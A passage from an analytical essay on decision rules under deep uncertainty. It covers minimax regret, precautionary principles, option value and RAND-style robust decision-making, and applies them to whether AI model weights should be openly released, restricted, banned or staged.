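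Minimax regret does avoid one problem with maximin. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe a scenario in which every option does very badly. Under maximin, such a scenario can decide the choice even if the options barely differ in it. Suppose someone adds a column for a world war, in which open release scores −100 and restricted access −101. Maximin then chooses open release because of that one-point difference alone. The regrets in the new column are only 0 and 1, so they have no effect on minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing by the worst cost and about 4% lower, at 0.329, when choosing by the largest regret, though these problems look nothing like a real policy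 choice.

Savage also objected that someone who follows maximin may go on acting as if she were completely ignorant no matter how much she learns. Manski gives a medical example in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. A planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial results for a new one. Under maximin she keeps the existing treatment whatever the trial finds, because the new one might still be worse and the good results might be luck. Under minimax regret she comes close to picking whichever treatment has done better. An official who applied maximin to open release, treating it as the new treatment, would learn nothing useful from safety tests unless they ruled out every worse outcome. But the economist Jörg Stoye found settings in which minimax regret also disregards the data, a result Manski lists among the arguments against the rule.

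Another argument for using regret is that it treats both kinds of error symmetrically. Conventional medical statistics allows a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, and a 10% to 20% chance of passing over one that is better. Manski sees no reason why a doctor who cares about patients should accept that imbalance. He shows that when a planner decides from trial data, the regret in each possible state of the world is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm it would cause. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same case for regret. Applied to AI, this means wrongly publishing a model and wrongly withholding it are weighed in the same way, and neither side starts with the burden of proof.

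Manski's rule also uses more of what a planner knows. If she knows only the range of possible payoffs for each of two options, and any combination within the ranges could occur, an option's largest regret is the other option's best payoff minus its own worst. If open release ranges from 0 to 100 and restricted access from 10 to 70, the largest regret is 70 − 0 = 70 for open release and 100 − 10 = 90 for restricted access, so the rule picks open release. In two-option cases like this, it always picks the range with the higher midpoint (here 50 against 40), as Hurwicz's rule does with a weight of one half.

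A planner who uses minimax regret will divide a population between two treatments if she can. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Suppose a government could open a fraction x of its country's models and restrict the rest, and that payoffs changed in proportion to x. The regret would be 60x under misuse and 70(1 − x) under abuse. These are equal when x is about 0.54. At that point the largest regret is about 32, compared with 60 if every model were open. But payoffs may not change in proportion, because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable open model, whereas patients who receive one drug don't usually affect those who receive another. Opening half the models may bring most of the misuse risk of opening all of them and, for the same reason, most of the protection against abuse.

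### A ban that nobody chooses

A third option is a state-enforced ban on powerful models. It scores 20 in the calm state, because almost everyone loses the benefits of the technology. It scores 90 under misuse, because attackers have few powerful models to use. It scores 0 under abuse, because a state strong enough to enforce the ban can keep the technology for itself. With this option added, the best payoffs in the three columns are 100, 90 and 80.

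| Option | Calm | Misuse | Abuse by those in control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Restricted access | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| State-enforced ban | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Restricted access wins once the ban is added, even though the ban itself is not chosen and the other two options have not changed. The ban raises the best available score under misuse from 60 to 90, which adds 30 points to the regret of both open release and restricted access in that case. The largest regret of open release therefore rises from 60 to 90, while that of restricted access stays at 70 because its worst case is abuse.

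The same three options form a cycle if officials compare them in pairs. Open release beats restricted access because its largest regret is 60, against 70 for restricted access. Restricted access beats the ban by the same test, 30 against 50, and the ban beats open release, 80 against 90. A committee that compares two options and then compares the winner with the third will always choose the option it held back, so whoever sets the agenda can pick the result. Anderson and Zachary give an example of such a cycle. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) therefore treats minimax regret as a rule for choosing from a given menu and does not try to derive a fixed ranking from it.

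### Whether dependence on the menu is a defect

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable extra strategy should not influence the choice among the others, a requirement decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had already studied decision rules by their axioms and called a requirement of this type row adjunction, after adding a row to the table. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* points out that Chernoff stated his view without arguing for it, and concludes that violating the requirement is not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret.

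That point about Chernoff is fair, but the intuition remains. If a developer publishes the weights and attackers use them, the victims are no better or worse off because a ministry once considered a ban. An official who cares only about what happens to people has no obvious reason to let the ban affect her choice between the other two options.

Defenders of the rule reply that regret measures performance against what was possible. Before the ban was an option, the best achievable result under misuse was 60. The ban raises it to 90, so open release falls further short than it seemed to. Hospitals judge treatments this way, and a therapy that compared well with older ones looks worse once a better drug exists. Some psychologists and economists also think people give up money to avoid learning that another choice would have been better, and for such people the available options are part of the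 outcome. The reply works only if the ban is feasible. If no government could enforce one, 90 was never achievable and the ban's row should not be in the table. Formal theory cannot settle whether a ban is feasible, because it takes the list of options as given.

The dependence also has limits. Under one of the axioms from which Stoye derived minimax regret, as Anderson and Zachary explain it, a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is better than all of them in at least one state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* uses a version of this axiom under the name independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. If the ban had scored 60 or less under misuse, adding it would have made no difference.

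Officials cannot keep regret and drop the dependence on irrelevant alternatives without bringing probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any continuous rule that ranks options by their regrets, never favours higher regret and ignores irrelevant alternatives must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. The table shows why expected regret avoids the dependence. With probabilities p for misuse and q for abuse, the expected regret of open release is 60p and that of restricted access is 30(1 − p − q) + 70q. Open release is lower when 9p < 3 + 4q, which is also the break-even line for expected value. Adding a ban to the options raises both expected regrets by the same amount, so the line doesn't move.

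Anderson and Zachary suggest a partial remedy, which is to measure each option against the median payoff in a state instead of the best, so that one extreme payoff can't set the benchmark. In the worked example, however, adding the ban still changes the choice. With two options, the median is the midpoint, and open release wins with a largest regret of 30, against 35 for restricted access. With the ban included, restricted access has the median payoff in every state, so its regret is always zero and it wins. The remedy does prevent a supporter of the ban from changing the result further by raising the ban's score under misuse from 90 to 9,000.

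### How extreme scenarios drive the answer

Planners of roads, flood defences and power grids use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". According to Anderson and Zachary, it appeals to public bodies because officials can follow a clear procedure without having to defend a probability. This lets them avoid any suspicion of favouritism in decisions that can determine whether private firms succeed or fail. Anderson and Zachary also show how much judgement the method still requires.

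In Anderson and Zachary's main case, National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Its 2015 report used five main scenarios and 14 minor ones, which varied such things as the severity of the winter. Each extra megawatt of capacity cost £49,000, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a loss of £17,000. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary got the same result when they repeated the analysis with only the two most extreme scenarios, both of them minor, so the five main scenarios had no influence on the recommendation.

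When the decision is a single quantity, such as how much to build, only the two extreme scenarios matter. Building more raises regret in the scenario with the lowest need and reduces it in the scenario with the highest, and the largest regret is smallest where those two curves cross. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, a decision about n continuous quantities depends on at most n + 1 scenarios. They conclude that the rule largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with the problem of choosing extreme scenarios. National Grid's later, more thorough tests supported its 2017 recommendation, but in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

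A choice among a few separate policies has no such mathematical limit. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, with three yes-or-no projects, removing any one of the five scenarios changes the selection. The AI table is closer to the electricity case. With the original two options, the misuse column determines the largest regret of open release, and the abuse column determines that of restricted access. Open release could score anything from 10 to 140 in the calm column without changing either figure, so most arguments about the everyday benefits of open models would not affect the choice.

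### Who writes the lists

Advocates who understand this can try to change either list. Anderson and Zachary show how a firm might do so when a planner selects among projects. In their example, the planner picks only Y when X, Y and Z are all on offer, but picks both X and Y without Z. A rival of the firm behind X could therefore keep X from being chosen by submitting Z, even without expecting Z to win.

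They also prove that if an option is the sole best in some state, someone can always make it win by adding a new option that does extremely well in that state and terribly in all the others. Suppose a supporter of open weights wants to undo the effect of the ban. She proposes a scheme to give every citizen the means to run powerful AI against an abusive government, and scores it at 0, 0 and 105. The largest regrets become 90 for open release, 95 for restricted access, 105 for the ban and 100 for the scheme, so open release wins again. Her opponents can reply that a score of 105 means the country would be better off under attempted tyranny with her scheme than in calm times with open release, which is hard to believe. This sort of manipulation works only if nobody checks the payoffs, whereas adding the ban changed the result without exaggerated payoffs.

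Scenarios are easier to manipulate, because it is hard to prove that a terrible event could not happen. Starting from the original two options, a safety advocate could add a column for an engineered pandemic, in which open release scores −100 and restricted access 50. Open release then has a regret of 150, and the rule selects restricted access. A supporter of open weights could respond with a column for permanent dictatorship, in which restricted access scores −200 and open release 40. Restricted access then has a regret of 240, and the rule selects open release. As under maximin, either side can keep adding columns, but here the rule favors the side that describes the scenario with the largest gap between the two options' scores.

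Anderson and Zachary propose letting officials rank scenarios by likelihood without giving each a probability. Officials can label scenarios as core or extreme, require each extreme scenario to be less likely than its core counterpart, and then choose the option with the lowest expected regret in the worst case these limits allow. This applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's idea to regret. In the example with the pandemic column alone, without the reply about dictatorship, suppose officials agree only that the pandemic is no more likely than ordinary misuse. The worst expected regret of open release is then the average of 60 and 150, or 105, and restricted access is still the better choice at 70. If they agree that the pandemic is at most a tenth as likely as ordinary misuse, the figure for open release drops to about 68, making it the better choice. Officials can therefore decide without estimating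 how likely abuse is, but they must agree on the relative likelihood of the two kinds of attack.

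## Legal and philosophical work on precautionary principles

Under maximin and minimax regret, officials start from a finished list of dangers, so either side can change the answer by adding a bad enough scenario. Lawyers and philosophers who work on precaution first ask how much evidence of a danger is needed to justify action. Their work grew out of health and environmental regulation. Officials often disregarded early warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it damaged the lungs, and by the time scientists proved it, it was too late to prevent much of the harm. The usual lesson is "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows that people have turned this slogan into many different rules, some of which conflict.

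### The Rio, Wingspread and European versions

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out one argument for delay but doesn't specify how much to do.

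*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, applies the Rio version to deliberate misuse. Uncertainty about whether someone will misuse the research is no reason to ignore the possibility, but risky experiments may still go ahead. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't dismiss the risk that an open model would help a terrorist, or that concentrated power would be abused, just because nobody has proved it. Both sides of the open-weights dispute could accept this version without changing their policies.

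A stronger version came from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met to define the principle. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. If the activity is publishing a powerful model, the developer must show that publication is safe. But keeping such a model private is also a new activity, so an open-access advocate can ask the company to prove that its sole control is safe. The Wingspread group also wanted the decision to be open and democratic, and to include the affected parties. A company that decides alone and in secret fails that requirement whether or not it publishes the model.

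The European Commission set out a third version in 2000, which subjects precaution to a review of costs and benefits. Officials must compare the consequences of acting and not acting, keep measures proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, and revise them as the science develops. The comparison covers more than economics, and health takes priority over money. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, European consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities acting under the principle may require a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

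The European version suits the AI dispute better than the Wingspread one in one respect, because officials who propose to restrict access would have to count the risk of abuse of concentrated power as a cost. But to compare costs and benefits they need some idea of how likely each is, and they turned to precaution because they lacked that information.

### A threat, a standard of evidence and a response

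In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel says every application of the principle has three parts, which he calls the "tripod": a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Changing these parts can produce very different rules. One of his examples is to ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another is to replace an activity with an alternative, where feasible, if some scientific evidence shows that it will lead to irreversible harm. An official using the first rule would ban open release as soon as someone described a possible attack, while one using the second would wait for evidence and then perhaps require staged access.

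In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons compared European laws and judgments by attributes that included the severity of the potential harm and the standard of evidence. Some philosophers also consider the strength of the recommendation, since a rule may require officials to act or merely permit them to.

The standard of evidence is the hardest part to set. If a bare possibility of harm is enough, officials would have to restrict ordinary search engines, which could conceivably help a terrorist. If they need proof, they can act only after an attack. Some philosophers also want regulators to give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety before they apply any rule. The philosopher Neil Manson objects to this in his review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.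 He argues that if scientists lean towards caution in judging a technology and regulators then apply a cautious rule to their report, the same potential harm is counted two or three times. This problem would arise if an AI laboratory treated every ambiguous test result as dangerous and then gave its findings to a regulator who required proof of safety.

Even with all three parts fixed, people disagree about which response is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. According to one scientific opinion, the treatment works; according to another, the lake will recover anyway; and according to a third, it will die regardless. The lake's death scores −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water scores −5.

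| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, one does nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of treating the lake (−17). Under minimax regret, one treats the lake, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson regards maximin as the true precautionary rule, since precaution means avoiding the worst. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Steel points out that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

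### Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic

Stephen Gardiner bases his version of the precautionary principle on maximin and on Rawls's three conditions for using it, which are unreliable probabilities, little interest in further gains and intolerable alternatives. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, and gives insurance as an everyday example. He also thinks his version shows that people arguing over climate change disagree about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about whether to take precautions when they do.

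The realism requirement makes it harder to reverse a decision by inventing a scenario. It is also the least controversial part of the theory. Hopster, writing about climate uncertainty, finds that all scholars of the principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. It is difficult to define "realistic" without using a probability. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether scientific arguments support the threat, based on criteria such as precedent, analogy and coherence with existing knowledge. He stresses that a threat can pass that test even if we think it almost certain not to happen.

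Both dangers of AI release would probably meet this requirement. People have attempted biological terrorism, and many leaders have used armies and police forces to seize and keep power. These precedents are close enough that an official couldn't honestly call one danger realistic and the other a fantasy. The requirement rules out far-fetched scenarios but doesn't resolve the main disagreement.

Steel raises a form of the triviality objection to maximin. Rules that normally conflict recommend the same action when Gardiner's conditions hold, so such cases don't show which rule to follow when precaution requires large sacrifices or might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects on different grounds, arguing that a handful of navigation practices fit our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.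 Steel's objection is more damaging for AI release, because restriction requires large sacrifices and may not end well.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Some versions of the principle drop the Rio declaration's limit to cost-effective measures. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses one such version, from Aven, which requires people to either take precautions or give up the activity. Sunstein's best-known criticism targets a still stronger rule, which requires people to avoid any course of action that threatens health, safety or the environment, whatever the cost of avoiding it and however unlikely the harm.

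*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates his charge with climate change. If countries don't cut emissions, many people will probably die by the end of the century, so the strong rule requires cuts. But cuts might cause economic changes that leave many people worse off, so the rule also forbids them. With AI, the strong rule likewise forbids open release because attackers might use the weights, and restricted access because the developer or a government might abuse its control. It also forbids staged access because the first users might leak the model or exploit their head start, which leaves an official who follows the rule strictly with no permitted option.

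Sunstein argues that the principle nonetheless seems to give clear advice because people tend to think about one vivid threat at a time and neglect its probability. Someone who has just read about engineered viruses will think precaution obviously means restriction, while someone who has been reading about surveillance states will think it obviously means openness. According to Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, the principle's supporters reply that people handle probabilities badly anyway and that the principle helps correct the error. It may do so when a danger is neglected, but when each side already fears a different danger, there is no obvious direction in which to correct.

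### Steel's reply

Steel describes the objection as a dilemma in which weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and strong versions are incoherent. He thinks several popular replies fail. One is to ignore threats below a fixed standard of evidence, but the harms of the precaution may also meet that standard. Another is to consider only the danger that matters in context, so that a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection needn't think about resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring plausible and significant side effects.

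A third reply rests on the common belief that it's worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. Steel answers that regulating is also an action. If a government bans the release of open weights and this helps a company entrench itself, the government has caused harm, so the belief counts against the regulation as much as against the release.

His own answer is proportionality, which he defines by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. He combines these with the meta-precautionary principle, which requires avoiding decision rules that let scientific uncertainty lead to paralysis.

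Steel says that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he does not consider a loss of that size catastrophic. A rule against activities that could plausibly cause a catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. The same argument would justify holding back an AI model for a month if attackers could use it to start a pandemic and the delay cost only some lost sales.

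### When both threats are catastrophic

A restriction can fail the consistency test if it could itself lead to catastrophe. A rule that people should restrict any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe supports a ban on open weights because of misuse. But if a ban leaves one company or government in sole control, and permanent tyranny is a plausible result, the same rule counts against the ban. The ban then fails the test, and so does a law that requires every model to be open. Steel accepts this sort of result. He says the principle can't justify an action that no version of it can consistently support, and he gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example.

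One way out is to change the standard of evidence so that only one threat meets it. If officials count only catastrophes with a precedent on the same scale, restriction looks dangerous and open release does not, because dictators have killed millions of people and terrorists with engineered viruses have not. If officials instead count only dangers that laboratories can measure in today's models, misuse may meet the standard through tests of biological and hacking skills, while a slow seizure of power would be very hard to test for. Both standards sound reasonable, so an open-access advocate could adopt the first and a safety advocate the second, apply Steel's requirements faithfully, and reach opposite conclusions.

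The more promising response is to look for a smaller precaution. A government could delay release for three months, let outside auditors examine the model during that time, and have the restriction lapse unless an independent body renews it. Such a delay gives nobody much chance to entrench themselves, so it could pass the test that an indefinite ban fails. Steel's reply is useful in the AI dispute mainly because it requires those who propose a restriction to design one that isn't itself a plausible route to tyranny. But a precaution weak enough to pass may also be too weak to stop a determined attacker, in which case the principle doesn't determine what to do.

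Much also depends on what counts as "catastrophic". Manson objects that Steel offers one clear case on each side without explaining what makes a health or economic outcome catastrophic, or how to compare the two. Readers may not need a definition to weigh a carbon tax against millions of victims, but they do need one to weigh mass death against permanent tyranny.

*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) formally analyzes the problem of several catastrophes using a lexical utility framework. In its simplest form, the decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. In the report's first table, suppose that open release under misuse (0) and restricted access under abuse (10) are the only catastrophes. Open release then leads to catastrophe with probability p and restricted access with probability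 q. Under this rule, officials should restrict access whenever p is greater than q.

To apply that rule, officials only have to judge which danger is more likely, which is easier to defend than two exact probabilities. But the rule lets a tiny difference in probability override everything else. If p is 10.1% and q is 10%, officials must restrict access, even though open release has an expected value of about 88 and restricted access about 63. The rule also needs a sharp line between catastrophe and ordinary harm. If the line is at a million deaths, a slightly higher chance of a million deaths outweighs every possible benefit, but the same increase in the chance of 999,999 deaths does not.

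Farber offers a gentler alternative, the α-precautionary principle. It resembles Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst outcomes, but it weights expected values under the plausible models of the world, giving α to the worst and 1 − α to the best. It therefore guards against losing the best case as well as suffering the worst. The earlier official thought that p could be as high as 0.6 and q at most 0.3. If he also thinks that neither can be lower than 0.1, open release has an expected value between 34 and 88 for him, and restricted access between 46 and 63. The principle then favors restricting access only if α is above about 0.68. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can understand the questions they must answer to use it, which are what extremes are plausible and how pessimistic to be.

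### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle but defends a narrower one for irreversible harm. He thinks regulators who know little about how likely or how large such a harm is should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. His argument rests on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Investors pay for option value when they buy the right to purchase shares at a fixed price next year.

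An invented example shows how it works. A developer can release a model now or wait for tests. Release gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous. Waiting costs 2 and reveals which is true, after which the developer releases a safe model and withholds a dangerous one. If d is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected values are:

- Release now: 10(1 − d) − 30d = 10 − 40d
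- Wait: 10(1 − d) − 2 = 8 − 10d

Waiting is better when 30d is greater than 2, which means the chance of danger exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%. A developer who compared release only with never releasing (worth 0) would release at any chance of danger below 25%. Waiting also makes agreement easier. An official who puts the danger at 10% and another who puts it at 70% would both choose to wait, although they would disagree about releasing the model if they had to decide today.

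The example assumes perfect tests. If tests catch a dangerous model only half the time but never raise a false alarm, the threshold doubles to 2/15, about 13%. The case for waiting is still good, because the developer needs only a rough lower bound on the danger.

Waiting can have another cost, however, because it leaves the model in a few hands. Let k be the chance that the people who hold it use the delay to entrench their control, with a loss of 30 on top of the other payoffs, and assume that immediate release would prevent this. The value of waiting falls to 8 − 10d − 30k, and waiting is now better only when

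d > k + 1/15

If k is 5%, the chance of danger must exceed about 12%. If k is 20%, it must exceed about 27%, and the official who put the danger at 10% no longer wants to wait. The decision therefore depends on the unknown probabilities again. Officials can do without exact figures for d and k if they agree that danger is more likely than entrenchment by at least seven percentage points, but this is close to what the two sides are arguing about. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss from entrenched control were 300 instead of 30, even a 1% chance of it would raise the threshold from 6.7% to about 17%.

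The recommendation reverses more abruptly when officials use no probabilities. Without the risk of entrenchment, both maximin and minimax regret favour waiting, because its worst outcome is −2, against −30 for immediate release, and its maximum regret is 2, against 28. When entrenchment is included as a possible outcome, waiting has a worst outcome of −32 and a maximum regret of 32, so both rules favour immediate release, however small k is.

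### Weights that nobody can recall and rulers whom nobody can remove

Sunstein recognises that precautions can also bring irreversible losses, as when a country spends money on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. The possible losses from AI misuse and from concentrated power are irreversible in different ways.

Publishing a model's weights is certain to be irreversible immediately, because copies can spread to any number of computers. The harm that follows is less certain. Defenders may learn to block the attacks that the model makes possible, but they can't undo deaths that have already happened. Restriction is easy to reverse at first, since the developer can still publish the weights later. It becomes harder to reverse if the developer or a government gains enough power to stop anyone from forcing publication. There may be no clear date on which that happens, so officials who extend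 a delay a month at a time could find that they can no longer end the restriction.

In his review, Manson notes that Steel in effect treats damage as irreversible when recovery takes a long time, and asks how long is too long. People have removed many rulers who looked permanent, sometimes after decades. If 40 years of tyranny counts as irreversible, the two dangers deserve similar treatment under Sunstein's principle. If only a permanent loss counts, supporters of openness have to argue that advanced AI would make a regime much harder to overthrow than any in the past, for instance because rulers would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

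The option to release later is also worth much less to the public if someone else decides when to use it. In the example, the developer releases the model as soon as the tests show it is safe, but a developer that profits from exclusive control has a reason to keep asking for more tests. A government that wants the benefits of waiting would therefore have to decide in advance who judges the results and when the restriction ends, while it can still enforce those decisions.

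## Modelling studies of policies that hold up across many futures

A government that decides in advance when a restriction will end, and who may extend it, has made an adaptive plan. Around 2000, RAND developed robust decision-making, a method for designing and testing such plans, and has since applied it to problems such as water supply and climate policy. Analysts build the table of options and states as they go. A computer fills in columns for hundreds or thousands of states, and the analysts add rows for new options when the existing ones fail too often.

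### How the method works

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method as running an ordinary analysis backwards. Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best response to it. People who disagree about the prediction then argue about that instead of the policy, and people who agree may adopt a plan that fails when the prediction turns out to be wrong. Robust decision-making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

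1. Decision-makers and other interested parties agree on the options, the goals and the uncertainties that matter. They don't have to agree on how likely anything is.
2. Analysts build a computer model that links each option to its consequences.
3. They run each option through the model many times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. Each combination is one future.
4. They search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's failures from its successes.
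5. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, test it again, and compare what each revision costs with the failures it prevents.

The cycle repeats until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 futures that varied six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 futures. The failures occurred when precipitation declined by at least 10%, the amount reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more severely than the agency expected.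 Without that combination, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand passed a set threshold. That cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which left 25 failures. Further measures could have prevented almost all of them but would have been harder to carry out.

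In another case, RAND examined whether renewing the federal terrorism insurance programme in 2007 would cost taxpayers money. Two government agencies had estimated that it would, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors across thousands of runs and found that the programme saved money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay. Lempert and his co-authors recommend asking what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another. In the worked example, the break-even line 9p = 3 + 4q gives the answer for open release and restricted access. That example can be solved with algebra because it has only two unknown probabilities, whereas the insurance problem needed a computer.

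The water agency could correct its plan every five years. AI developers and governments would have fewer chances to correct theirs once model weights were published or power became entrenched.

### Staged access as a third option

An analyst who saw open release fail under misuse and restricted access fail under abuse would look for a revised policy that reduces both failures. Staged access is an obvious candidate. It would give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers got the model, and wider access later would make it harder for a few people to dominate everyone else. Suppose, again for illustration, that staged access scores 80 in the calm state, 35 under misuse and 40 under abuse. The last two columns count the states in which each option reaches a pass mark.

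| Option | Calm | Misuse | Abuse by those in control | Largest regret | Passes at 30 | Passes at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Restricted access | 70 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Staged access | 80 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 3 | 1 |

Staged access wins under maximin, because its worst payoff is 35, and under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 40. The pass marks illustrate robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does acceptably well in the widest range of futures. At a pass mark of 30, staged access passes in all three states and the others pass in two. At 50, staged access passes only in the calm state, while the others still pass in two. At 65, open release wins alone because it still passes in two states, while the others pass only in the calm state. Three officials could therefore agree on every payoff and still disagree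 about the policy because they set different pass marks. Anyone who knows the payoffs can also pick a pass mark to suit a favourite option, so officials should set it before they see the results.

A pass mark also does not show how badly an option fails. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, discusses a study of Boston's reservoirs that identified the climates in which the chance of meeting demand in a given year would fall below 95%. This sorted climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Forecasters can judge the chances of two broad groups more credibly than those of many detailed climates, but the "too dry" group contains both mild and severe shortages. Similarly, at a pass mark of 50, staged access fails under misuse with 35 and open release fails with 0, and each counts as one failure. Open release would still have only one failure if its payoff were −1,000.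 Officials worried about catastrophe would need a second, lower mark that an option must meet in every future.

Staged access does well in the table largely because its payoffs reflect an assumption that it partly works against both dangers. Suppose the first users leak the model before defenders are ready, and some of them also use their head start to entrench themselves. If the payoffs of staged access then become 80, 5 and 5, maximin again selects restricted access, whose worst payoff is 10. Minimax regret again selects open release, because the largest regret of staged access rises to 75. To win under maximin, staged access needs a payoff above 10 in both bad states. To win under minimax regret, it needs more than 20 under abuse and more than 0 under misuse, if its calm payoff stays at 80. These requirements are modest, but supporters of a compromise still have to show that it meets them,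 because any middle option will look robust if its designer gives it a decent payoff in every state.

### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Supporters of robust decision-making distrust best-guess probabilities because a policy that looks best on one guess could be disastrous on another that the evidence also allows. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the method avoids such guesses. Saying that a policy does well in more futures than its rivals requires measuring how many futures there are of each kind, and counting them equally looks a lot like treating them as equally likely. Operations researchers acknowledged in 1972 that counting acceptable outcomes gives the same ranking as maximising expected value with equal probabilities, if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0.

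At a pass mark of 50, open release and restricted access tie with two passes each. Splitting misuse into biological and cyber misuse gives restricted access passes in three of the four states and open release in two. Splitting abuse instead, into abuse by companies and abuse by governments, gives open release three passes and restricted access two. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the states, which was also the objection to equal probabilities.

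Using thousands of futures doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the range for each input and how to sample from it. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a RAND study that compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two. There were too many combinations of assumptions to test them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent them. The study found conditions under which the combined policy could beat the tax alone, for example when consumers differed in their preferences and new technologies became cheaper as more people used them. Unlike a claim that the combined policy wins in most futures, this finding doesn't depend on how many of the 1,611 futures met those conditions.

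One way to defend counting is to count sets of probabilities instead of futures. In the worked example, each option could be scored by the share of possible pairs of values for p and q that give it an acceptable expected value, with every pair counted equally. If the minimum acceptable value is 30, staged access passes for all pairs, open release for about 89% and restricted access for about 87%. If the minimum is 50, open release passes for about 69%, staged access for 50% and restricted access for about 47%.

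Savage objects that the weights can be used to average the probabilities, which produces a single set of probabilities. Here the average is one third each for calm, misuse and abuse, so equal weighting leads back to equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one of the pairs were correct. When evidence is very thin, perhaps no pair is correct, and the reasonable response is to keep the whole set in mind. The weights then resemble votes on a committee. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because writers on robust decision-making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist. The reply also doesn't work for weights on futures, since exactly one future will happen.

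A better reply may be that analysts don't have to choose by counting futures. Helgeson argues that these methods mainly help people work out which options and conditions deserve attention before they apply a rule for choosing. The water agency could learn which three conditions threatened its plan without treating 120 failures out of 200 as a 60% chance of failure. Counting is also harmless when a revised plan fails only in futures where the old plan failed too, because the revision is then at least as good however the futures are weighted. But open release and restricted access fail in different futures. A model can describe those futures in detail, but officials still have to judge which failure is more likely or worse.

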